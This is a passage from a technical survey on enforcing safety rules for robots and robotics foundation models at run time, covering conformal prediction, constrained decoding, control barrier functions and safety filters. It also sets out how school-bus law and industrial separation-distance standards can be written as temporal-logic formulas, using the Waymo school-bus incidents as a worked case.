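Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues used 800 runs from the new conditions to estimate the shift. An engineer with that many runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need the robust method. The researchers explain that they made this estimate only to validate the method, and that in practice ε is a tuning parameter. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the engineer guesses the shift.

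If a robot acts on warnings and all other runs stay the same, ε is at most the share of runs in which it acts. If it brakes in 3% of runs, the total variation distance is at most 0.03. The rank for the example is then 196, the same as for an ordinary bound with a failure rate of 2%. The method in effect counts every run with braking as a possible failure, so the bound is no evidence that braking works.

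*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to simulated drone swarms. Its logic adds spatial operators to STL, so it can require, for example, that a drone always stay connected to another one flying below 50 m. Reducing the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced estimated distribution shifts of 0.077 to 0.145, depending on the number of drones. With five drones and 500 calibration runs, the ordinary bound held less often than the 80% target, while the robust bound met it.

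In a separate test with a 70% target, the robust direct bound held in 78% of runs with an LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. With 100 test runs, chance could easily explain the convolutional network's one-point shortfall. The transformer's forecasts were the least accurate, which widened the margin and raised its percentage. The monitor also has to keep up with the drones. For ten drones, the direct method took 0.09 seconds per run, and the indirect method based on states took 7.8 seconds.

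### Using new data after deployment

Another approach gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. If wet floors made up 10% of the calibration runs but make up 40% of the new ones, each wet run counts four times and each dry run two-thirds. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such weights when learning STL formulas from recorded behaviour. Their method needs a small dataset from deployment and an estimate of how much more or less likely each run has become. It works when the mix of situations changes but the behaviour within each situation stays the same, which would not be true if pedestrians began reacting differently to a braking robot.

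Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin when an error exceeds it and narrows it otherwise. Over a long period, the share of errors beyond the margin approaches the chosen rate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider time-averaged guarantees like this undesirable for safety. A robot's prediction errors could exceed the margin ten times in the first week and rarely afterwards, and still meet the long-run rate.

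Their own method updates the robot's plan in rounds. In each round, the robot executes the current plan many times, and conformal prediction gives a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before changing the plan, a program adds a margin to this radius. The margin is the size of the change multiplied by a sensitivity, which is an upper bound on how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change. Suppose the robot is a car, the radius is 0.6 m, the new plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², and the sensitivity is 1.5 m for each 1 m/s² of change. The margin is then 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 m, so the new plan has to allow for the pedestrian being up to 0.9 m from the predicted path. After the next round, the radius may shrink again.

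Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated this on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, and believe it is the first method with valid safety guarantees for such interactions. The method needs an initial radius that is already safe and a known limit on how people react, and that limit is hard to justify for real pedestrians. It also needs new calibration runs for every update. Their formula requires at least 922 calibration runs per round for a 5% failure rate and a 1% risk that the runs are misleading. Each plan is a fixed sequence of controls for a whole episode, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that departs from its plan mid-episode because of a warning.

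## Enforcing safety rules on robotics foundation models at run time

A monitor's warning prevents harm only if something changes the robot's actions in response. Robotics foundation models are far too large to verify with the proof methods that work on collision-avoidance networks, and users may want to add rules, such as a forbidden room or a deadline, long after training. Several research groups therefore leave the trained network as it is and change or block its actions while the robot runs.

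### Hard and soft decoding in SafeDec

SafeDec, the method in *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, works with policies that choose from a short list of actions. The researchers applied it to three pretrained policies that drive a household robot to objects such as an alarm clock. At each step, the robot can take actions such as moving 0.2 m forward or turning 30 degrees. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer learned by reinforcement learning, and Flare is a version of SPOC with further reinforcement learning.

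The network outputs a score zᵢ for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Before this happens, SafeDec uses the unicycle model to predict the robot's next state for each action and evaluates the STL formula on that state. Hard decoding then sets

zᵢ′ = −∞ if the predicted state violates the formula, and zᵢ′ = zᵢ otherwise.

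A score of −∞ gives a probability of zero. Soft decoding instead adds a bonus to every score:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + β e^(αρᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the robustness value of the predicted state, α sets how quickly the bonus grows with it, and β sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose the robot faces a forbidden zone 0.1 m away. A step forward would take it 0.1 m into the zone, while a turn leaves it where it is. With α = 1 and β = 10, the probabilities are:

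| Action | Score | Robustness value | Original | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | −0.1 | 67% | 0% | 21% |
| Turn left | 1 | 0.1 | 24% | 73% | 58% |
| Turn right | 0 | 0.1 | 9% | 27% | 21% |

The exponential can also make harmless actions practically impossible. If the same robot is 3 m from the zone, a step forward gets a bonus of 164 and a turn gets 201, and the difference of about 36 all but rules out the step. A smaller α weakens this effect, and a bonus that stopped growing at a comfortable margin would avoid it.

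Both versions only approximate the ideal the paper identifies, which is the policy's own distribution over whole action sequences, restricted to those that obey the rule. Suppose a policy is equally likely to pass a table on the left or the right, and 90% of its left-hand routes later enter a forbidden zone, while none of its right-hand routes do. Under the ideal distribution, the robot would go left 9% of the time (0.05/0.55). With hard decoding, it still goes left half the time because the first step to the left doesn't break the rule, and the program usually has to force it off the policy's chosen route later.

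### Results in simulated homes

The researchers ran 200 episodes in simulated homes for each policy under each of two rules. The avoidance rule required the robot to stay out of randomly placed regions of 1 m², and the geofence rule required it to stay inside a randomly chosen set of rooms. They also tested a simple filter that replaces every forbidden action with a turn on the spot. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that obeyed the rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

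| Rule and policy | Unmodified | Filter | Hard decoding | Soft decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoidance: Flare | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoidance: PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Geofence: SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence: Flare | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
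| Geofence: PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

Hard decoding raised compliance with the avoidance rule from 72–77% to 100%, and soft decoding raised it to 83–93%. The paper's text differs from its table in two places. The filter's compliance with the avoidance rule is 97% in the text but 100% in the table. In the text, hard decoding lowers task success by 5 to 10 percentage points, but in the table the drop ranges from 1 point (Flare, avoidance) to 13.5 points (Flare, geofence).

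The table makes hard decoding look worse than it is, because the unmodified policies' successes include runs that broke the rule. Unmodified SPOC followed the avoidance rule in 72% of its runs, so at most 72% both followed the rule and succeeded. With hard decoding, 72.5% did both. For Flare, the rate was at most 75.5% without hard decoding and 81% with it, and for PoliFormer, at most 77% without and 78.5% with. Under the geofence rule, the rates with hard decoding were 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points below this upper limit, which an unmodified policy would reach only if every run that followed the rule also succeeded.

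Hard decoding also completed the task more often than the filter in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but probably not all six. With hard decoding, the robot takes another action that the policy rates highly, while the filter always turns the robot.

In the soft version, β needs tuning for each policy. For PoliFormer, raising β up to 10 improved both obedience and task success, but raising it further improved obedience and reduced success. For Flare, raising β improved obedience but reduced success throughout.

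To test the effect of an inaccurate dynamics model, the researchers added random errors of 0.01 m (5% of a forward step) and 1 degree (3.3% of a turn) to each step. Compliance with the safety rules fell only slightly for all three policies. This is a mild test, because SafeDec predicts each step from the robot's actual position, so the errors cannot add up. An error in the position SafeDec starts from would do more harm, because SafeDec would check the rule at the wrong place.

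### Why checking one step ahead can fail

The perfect scores of hard decoding also depend on the kind of robot. In the unicycle model that SafeDec uses, the robot has no momentum and finishes each step at rest. If its current position is permitted, turning on the spot is also permitted. The robot therefore always has a permitted action, so checking the next state is enough.

A robot that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 1 m to stop. If a wall is 0.5 m ahead, the robot will travel about 0.2 m in the next 0.1 seconds and still be 0.3 m from the wall, so a check of only the next state permits every action. But the collision is already unavoidable, because even if the robot brakes fully and immediately, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

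The check therefore has to include speed. A suitable quantity is the distance that would remain after full braking,

h = d − v²/4,

where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, h is −0.5, so the state counts as unsafe although the robot has not touched anything. If h never falls below zero, the robot never hits the wall.

### Control barrier functions and backup controllers

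A function such as h is a *control barrier function* if, in every state concerned, the robot has a control that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant. The general definition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give in *Control Barrier Functions*, replaces kh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot has plenty of room and more slowly as it gets closer to the limit. At h = 0, it must not fall at all. Ames and colleagues state that a robot that starts with h at or above zero stays there for as long as a continuous controller meets the condition. If a disturbance pushes the robot slightly outside the safe set, the same controller brings it back.

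For the robot approaching the wall, the condition limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ 2(kh/v − 1).

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may hold its speed at 3 m from the wall but not increase it. At 1.5 m it has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 1 m, where h is zero, it has to brake at 2 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With k = 10 it could hold its speed until it was 1.2 m away but would then have to brake much more abruptly.

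A safety filter enforces the condition by replacing the policy's output with the closest control that satisfies it. At 1.5 m from the wall with k = 1, it would change an acceleration of +1 m/s² to −1.5 m/s² and leave an output of −2 m/s² unchanged. For most robots whose equations are linear in the controls, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Finding h is the difficult part. If h were the distance d, its rate of change would be −v whatever the robot's acceleration, so the filter could not change it by adjusting the acceleration. The h above is also valid only if the robot can brake at 2 m/s².

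The *Simplex architecture*, a long-established scheme for safety-critical systems, needs no such function. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor decides when to switch to the backup. Here the backup could be full braking. Before each 0.1-second step at 2 m/s, the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop in time after the step. The step covers 0.2 m and braking takes another 1 m, so the monitor switches if the wall is less than 1.2 m away. The filter in the SafeDec experiment is a variant of this scheme, with a turn on the spot as its backup.

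A backup can let the robot resume its task instead of stopping it for good. *SafeLoop* (2026) rolls a robot arm back when a risk arises and then lets the policy continue. For one model, this reduced the share of simulated runs with hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success barely changed (67.7% and 68.2%).

### A filter for robots that work from camera images

*Vision-language-action models* are robotics foundation models that extend a vision-language model to output robot actions. Many of them output continuous arm movements, so there is no list of actions to block, but a filter can adjust the commanded velocity. It first needs to know where the obstacles are. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter called AEGIS that obtains this information in several stages:

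1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detection network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its outline into a cloud of points in space.
3. A program removes stray points and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
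4. The distance between the two ellipsoids serves as h. The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while satisfying the barrier condition with k = 10.

The filter itself takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues tested it with the model π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes, with obstacles next to the target or in the arm's path. When the hand could both move and rotate, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Average task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an arm that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way to the target. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

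Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the first two stages identify and locate the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Almost a third of the runs still contained a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector put the object in the wrong place. The clean-up in the third stage also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The hand is the only part of the robot with an ellipsoid, so nothing stops the forearm from hitting things.

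The filter can also cause failures. To avoid an obstacle, it may lift the arm higher than it ever was in the training data, and the policy then behaves erratically and fails to return to the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on more varied demonstrations. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) changes the filter instead. Many of these policies output a series of movements at once, so the filter adjusts the movements jointly. In one example, this steers the hand around a bottle while it continues towards its goal.

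### Deadlines and sequences

A barrier function for obstacles does not enforce a rule such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. For such rules, Yüksel and Aksaray use a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula that expresses the rule. A program simulates each action on the foundation model's list, followed by the second policy until the time limit. It blocks the action if the simulated path violates the formula, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions proportionally. The result is the distribution over permitted actions that is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

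Suppose the robot is 10 steps from its charger and has 12 steps left to reach it. It may take one step away, because it will then be 11 steps from the charger with 11 left. After that, the program blocks every action that does not bring the robot closer. The robot can search freely for the television remote control at first, and the program restricts its search only as the deadline approaches.

This method avoids the problem in the braking example because every permitted action leaves at least one permitted action for the next step, the one the helper policy would take. This is guaranteed only if the helper can satisfy the formula from the starting position and the dynamics model is exact. If the model is wrong, the robot may reach a state with no permitted action. The program then follows the helper, but without a guarantee.

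In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop and also visit three regions within 180 steps while staying out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray trained one helper with TGPO, which splits a formula into timed subgoals, and another with a funnel-based reward. In 200 runs per combination, the unmodified policies never satisfied the formula and the modified ones always did. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

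| Method | SPOC | PoliFormer | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With the funnel-based helper | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| With the TGPO helper | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

All these runs used one house, and the simulated robot presumably moved just as the dynamics model predicted, so the perfect compliance confirms the proof more than it tests the method. The success rates are more informative. SPOC, which learned only from demonstrations, had the largest drop in success, probably because it had rarely seen the places where the rule sent it. The choice of helper also mattered, since TGPO apparently left the robot fewer permitted actions, although both helpers satisfied the same formula.

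### Choosing between learned behaviours

A simulation can show how far the robot is from its goal when the task is "reach the charger", but for "switch on the light" the robustness value is −1 until the light is on, whether the robot's hand is moving towards the switch or away from it. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to predict which event of this kind, such as the light turning on, will happen next after a short series of movements. They train it on the same demonstrations as the policy.

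At run time, the policy generates candidate movements, 32 in one of the tests. A program has already turned the LTL formula into an *automaton*, a diagram whose states record which parts of the instruction the robot has completed. The program estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each state and gives a higher value to states closer to completion. Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer, then switch on the light", and the values are 0.25 at the start, 0.5 once the drawer is open and 1 at the end. A movement with an 80% chance of opening the drawer scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. One that will almost certainly switch on the light scores 0.25, because switching on the light doesn't count until the drawer is open. The robot carries out the movement likely to open the drawer, and the program then compares new candidates.

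Zoellner and colleagues trained a simulated arm on six hours of recorded human play. The recordings did not demonstrate the six composite instructions used in testing, but the arm carried them out with an average success rate of 94.3%, over 50 runs per instruction. They also trained a real arm on 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring from it into one or both of two bowls. In all five attempts, the arm alternated between pouring into the left and right bowls for three full rounds.

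An optional addition handles safety rules that have a useful robustness value, such as staying out of a region. It predicts the result of the chosen movement with a learned dynamics model, then shifts the movement to raise that value. The share of runs that both completed the task and obeyed the rule rose from 14% to 92.7% on average over three rules. For a rule about the angle of the hand, the share reached only 82%. The addition is a soft constraint, so it does not guarantee that the rule is obeyed. Zoellner and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the instructions either, because the program looks only one event ahead. For example, a movement that opens the drawer may leave the arm where it cannot reach the switch.

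### Training the policy to be safe

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, change the policy itself. They started from SPOC and continued its training in simulated homes with two signals, a reward for completing the task and a cost of 1 for each safety violation. The training problem is to

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b.

During training, a weight λ multiplies the cost. The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit b and falls once the cost is below it, so nobody has to choose a fixed penalty in advance. Zhang and colleagues set b to 20% of the cost that Flare converged to, which was about 2.3 for the task of finding an object. The simulated homes contained narrow corners, fragile objects close together, knives near table edges and hot stoves.

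| Task | Flare: success | Flare: cost per run | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The reported 83.58% reduction is in the total safety cost across the three tasks. The reported 3.85% gain in task success appears to be relative and corresponds to about 3 percentage points. Flare was trained without any safety signal, so a fairer comparison is with a version of Flare trained with violations subtracted from its reward. SafeVLA's safety cost was 66% lower than that version's.

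SafeVLA showed its clearest advantage over Flare when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots tasks they could not complete. Flare had an average cost of 71.68 from repeated collisions and similar behaviour, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. Training on varied hazards also lowered the cost. A policy trained in single rooms without the special hazards had a cost of 5.01 for finding objects, nearly three times that of the full method.

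However, the limit applies only to an average, so a policy can meet a limit of 2.3 with nine runs free of violations and a tenth that contains 23. The average can also rise in new surroundings. Changing the colours in the scenes raised the average for finding and picking up an object from 8.98 to 15.34 (the main table gives the starting value as 8.08).

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and higher task success. It trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid a violation, which is what h indicates for the robot near the wall. Training focuses on the task when the robot can, and on recovery when it is close to unsafe states. Because this h is a learned estimate, it does not prove that the robot will stay safe.

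### New rules compared with new assumptions

The methods differ in how easily a user can add a rule and in what they need to know while the robot runs:

| Method | To add a rule | Needed at run time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDec, hard decoding | write an "always" formula | robot's position, dynamics model | every predicted next state obeys the rule |
| AEGIS | define a new h | obstacle's position and shape, model of the hand's motion | the hand avoids one correctly enclosed obstacle |
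| Distribution shaping | write a formula and produce a helper policy | position, map, exact dynamics model | the whole formula holds |
| Runtime composition | write a formula about events with known labels | a detector for these events | none |
| SafeVLA | define a cost and retrain | only the policy's usual inputs | none for a single run |

If a hospital closes a corridor for cleaning, an operator can enter the closed area as a formula and SafeDec can enforce it from the next step. Retraining for such a temporary rule would be excessive, since Zhang and colleagues trained for 15 to 25 million steps per task. Distribution shaping takes more effort than SafeDec but less than retraining. It leaves the foundation model unchanged, but a new deadline or region would usually require a new helper policy, which Yüksel and Aksaray produced with reinforcement learning.

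Methods that enforce formulas at run time need an accurate estimate of the robot's position. If the estimate may be wrong by 0.3 m, every forbidden zone must be enlarged by 0.3 m on all sides to keep the robot safe. A square zone of 1 m² then covers up to 2.56 m², and a gap of 0.9 m between two zones shrinks to 0.3 m for the robot's centre. A robot with poor localisation may therefore be unable to get through a door without breaking a rule. SafeVLA avoids this problem in simulation because its policy works directly from images, but on a real robot Zhang and colleagues also used a separate network to estimate the positions of objects.

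Hard decoding seems the better choice for rules about fixed places if the robot is slow and has a reliable map. A faster robot also needs a barrier function or a tested backup controller. Training is better for hazards that are hard to describe in coordinates, such as a crowded shelf of glasses. The two approaches also complement each other, because a policy that has learned to keep its distance from obstacles would probably trigger the filter less often, and the filter would then push it into unfamiliar situations less often.

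## Writing legal and industrial safety rules as formulas

SafeDec and the other run-time methods that use logic start from a finished formula. Laws and industrial standards are written in natural language, so someone has to decide what each word means for a machine. This section translates two rules into formulas: a driver's duty to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and the distance an industrial robot must keep from a person.

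### Waymo vehicles and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already occurred.

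Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the path. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the prediction method is a neural network.

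Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

By late January 2026, the Austin school district in Texas had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). At least four of Austin's came after the update, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. The fault in the recall report also does not explain all the earlier violations. It concerns cars that had at least begun to stop, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year,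 videos show* describes recordings in which some cars didn't stop at all.

The best-documented later case is from 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A Waymo car coming towards a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents but cannot enforce rules, has not yet determined a probable cause. According to Talk1370, it later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation.

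On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect and what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

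### From the duty to a formula

Let v be the car's speed in metres per second and d the distance from its front bumper to the bus in metres. A third signal, "duty", is true while a bus with active signals is ahead and the law requires this car to stop for it. The simplest formula is

G(duty → v = 0).

No car can satisfy it, because it requires the car to stand still the instant the lights come on. The speed limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s. Braking from that speed at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 5.2 seconds and 41 m. A second version allows time for this and replaces zero with a tolerance:

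G(duty begins → F[0,6](v ≤ 0.1)).

The Atlanta car could satisfy this formula, since it stopped before driving around the bus. The duty is to stop and then remain stopped, which takes an "until":

G(duty begins → F[0,6]((v ≤ 0.1 and d > 0) U[0,600] signals off)).

Within six seconds, the car must have stopped before reaching the bus, and it must stay there until the signals turn off. The condition d > 0 excludes a car that stops only after passing the bus.

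This version still has two faults. First, "until" requires its second condition to come true within the 600 seconds, so if a bus breaks down and flashes its lights for 11 minutes, the waiting car violates the formula. Adding "or the car stays stopped for the whole 600 seconds" fixes this. Second, in tools whose "until" requires both conditions to hold at the final moment, a car that is still braking when the signals turn off must come to a complete stop.

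The lights may also come on when the car is already close. At 35 mph and 30 m from the bus, a car braking at 3 m/s² cannot stop in time, but one braking at 8 m/s² needs only 15 m. The rule can be written so that the duty begins only if d ≥ v²/(2a), but someone then has to choose the deceleration a. Choosing 3 m/s² exempts this driver, while choosing 8 m/s² requires an emergency stop that could cause a collision from behind. Without this condition, the formula would require cars closer than 15 m to stop faster than their brakes allow.

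### What counts as a duty and as an active signal

Much of the law is in the definition of "duty". The Texas statute has limited exceptions for physically divided highways, according to a summary by the law firm Reyes Law. East Oltorf Street has five lanes, including one for left turns, but no physical divider, so the exception did not apply to the oncoming car. Washington State exempts oncoming drivers on any road with three or more marked lanes, so the same car would have had no duty to stop there. A fleet that operates in several states therefore needs a separate definition of "duty" for each, and a map that distinguishes a raised median from a painted one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varies by location.

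The Atlanta car came from a side street, so it was neither behind the bus nor facing it. If d were measured along the bus's road, it would have been undefined until the car had already turned in front of the children.

Sources also differ on when the duty ends. NewsNation says that Texas drivers must wait until the bus moves again, while Waymo's recall report refers to the lights and the stop arm. These conditions give different results if a bus turns its lights off and then waits for a gap in traffic. The recall report also joins the two signals with "and/or". If either one alone makes the bus's signals active, the car must wait until both are off, but if it takes both, the car may go as soon as one is off.

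NHTSA's information request defines the behaviour under investigation more broadly, to include passing a bus that is only preparing to load, for instance when its stop arm is starting to extend. A formula in which the duty starts at that point would be stricter than one in which it starts when the arm is fully out.

The car also has to perceive the signals, and flashing red lights are dark part of the time. If each dark phase lasts half a second and the software judges every camera frame separately, "signals off" becomes true during each dark phase, and the formula allows the car to go while children are boarding. Developers can avoid this with a derived signal that stays true for, say, two seconds after the last flash. Waymo told reporters that it met with the Austin district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are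 Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

A passing truck can hide the lights for longer than two seconds, so "signals off" should mean that the car has seen the lights off, rather than that it no longer sees them on. A different Waymo recall suggests that this matters in practice. In May 2026, according to a car-news site's description of the filing (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*), a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, then moved forward and collided with another vehicle after cross-traffic briefly hid the officer.

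### When two rules conflict

The fault in the recall report was a conflict between two reasonable rules, one to stay stopped for a school bus and one to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. A planner can handle such conflicts by giving each violation a cost and choosing the action with the lowest total. Suppose that passing the bus costs 15 points and blocking a priority vehicle costs 1 point per second:

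| Action | Collisions | Passing the bus | Blocking a priority vehicle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20 seconds | 20 |
| Drive on | 0 | 1 | 0 seconds | 15 |

The planner drives on. If it wrongly predicts that the car is blocking someone, it passes a school bus for no reason at all.

A strict ranking prevents this trade. The planner compares the actions on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Here both actions cause no collisions and waiting is better on the second rule, so the planner waits without comparing them on the third. It does this no matter how long it predicts that waiting will block another vehicle. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed a format for such rankings called a *rulebook*, which can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. Waymo's remedy changed the priority between the same two rules, although it's unclear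 from the recall report whether the software uses costs or a ranking.

In a strict ranking, violating a higher rule by one centimetre outweighs any violation of a lower one, so the higher rules need tolerances. The categories must also be fine enough to separate cases that people would rank differently. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call and an empty city bus are both priority vehicles, but few people would rank them equally against a stopped school bus.

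Writing the exception into the rule removes some conflicts. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) does this for German motorways. Its safe-distance rule gives a driver a few seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in.

No ranking would have helped on 12 January, because the assistant had answered "No". A monitor using that answer would have treated the duty as absent, and the car's behaviour would have satisfied the formula.

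### How often people break the same rule

Human drivers pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street during the same stop, and NewsNation reports that the Austin district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations in the months after August 2025. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company is confident its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but testing it requires the number of encounters with stopped buses as well as the number of violations. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle.

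A predictor with the law built in as a hard constraint would have predicted that all five of those drivers on East Oltorf Street would stop. The training data for a policy that imitates local drivers would include many examples of cars passing school buses.

An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but the Waymo cars kept reoffending. Every car in the fleet ran software with the same fault, so ticketing one did not change how the others drove. Shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could change human drivers' behavior.

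### The distance between a person and a robot

The industrial rule is easier to write down because it was a formula from the start. Some factory robots work without a fence and stop when a person comes too close. The *protective separation distance* says how close is too close. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 whose content the International Organization for Standardization moved into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in the 2025 revision. In simplified form, the distance is

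S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + U,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot then takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. U combines several allowances, such as errors in the measured positions and how far an arm can reach before the sensor detects it.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the standard assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. A learned predictor might instead forecast that a particular worker will approach at only 0.5 m/s. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, the two assumptions give:

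| Part of the distance | Standard assumption, 1.6 m/s | Forecast, 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 0.65 m |

With the forecast, the area around the robot in which a person triggers a stop would be 64% smaller, which could prevent many interruptions on a busy production line.

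Suppose the forecast is wrong and the worker walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot begins its stop when the two are 0.65 m apart. In the 0.4 s it needs to come to rest, they would together cover 0.89 m, so they collide even if every measurement is exact. With steady braking, contact happens after 0.27 s, when the robot is still moving at 0.44 m/s. The allowance for uncertainty covers forecasts that are slightly too low, but only up to a true speed of 1.0 m/s and only if nothing else uses it up.

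Conformal prediction could add a margin for forecast errors. If the forecast speed is too low by more than 0.3 m/s in at most 5% of approaches, the system could respond to a forecast of 0.5 m/s by assuming 0.8 m/s and keeping a distance of 0.77 m. But with 200 approaches per shift, up to ten on average would still be faster than assumed.

Slowing the robot reduces the separation distance more than the forecast does. With the same deceleration, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s stops in 0.075 s and less than 1 cm. Its separation distance is 0.51 m, even if the person is assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s. The forecast would therefore be better used to decide when to slow down early, while the standard assumption still determines when the robot must stop. A wrong forecast would then waste some production time or cause an unnecessary stop, but the protection would stay the same.

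The standard assumption that people move at 1.6 m/s is a convention about how they behave in factories, so a proof based on it does not cover a worker who runs. At a running speed of 3 m/s, the same robot would need 1.65 m.

Writing the rule in STL also takes some care. The obvious formula, G(d ≥ S) with d as the distance between person and robot, condemns a robot that does everything right. Such a robot starts its stop when the person is 1.09 m away. A tenth of a second later the distance is 0.83 m and the robot is still moving at full speed, because its reaction time has only just ended. The rule is a response to an event, as with the school bus:

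G(d < S → F[0,0.4](v_r ≤ 0.01)).

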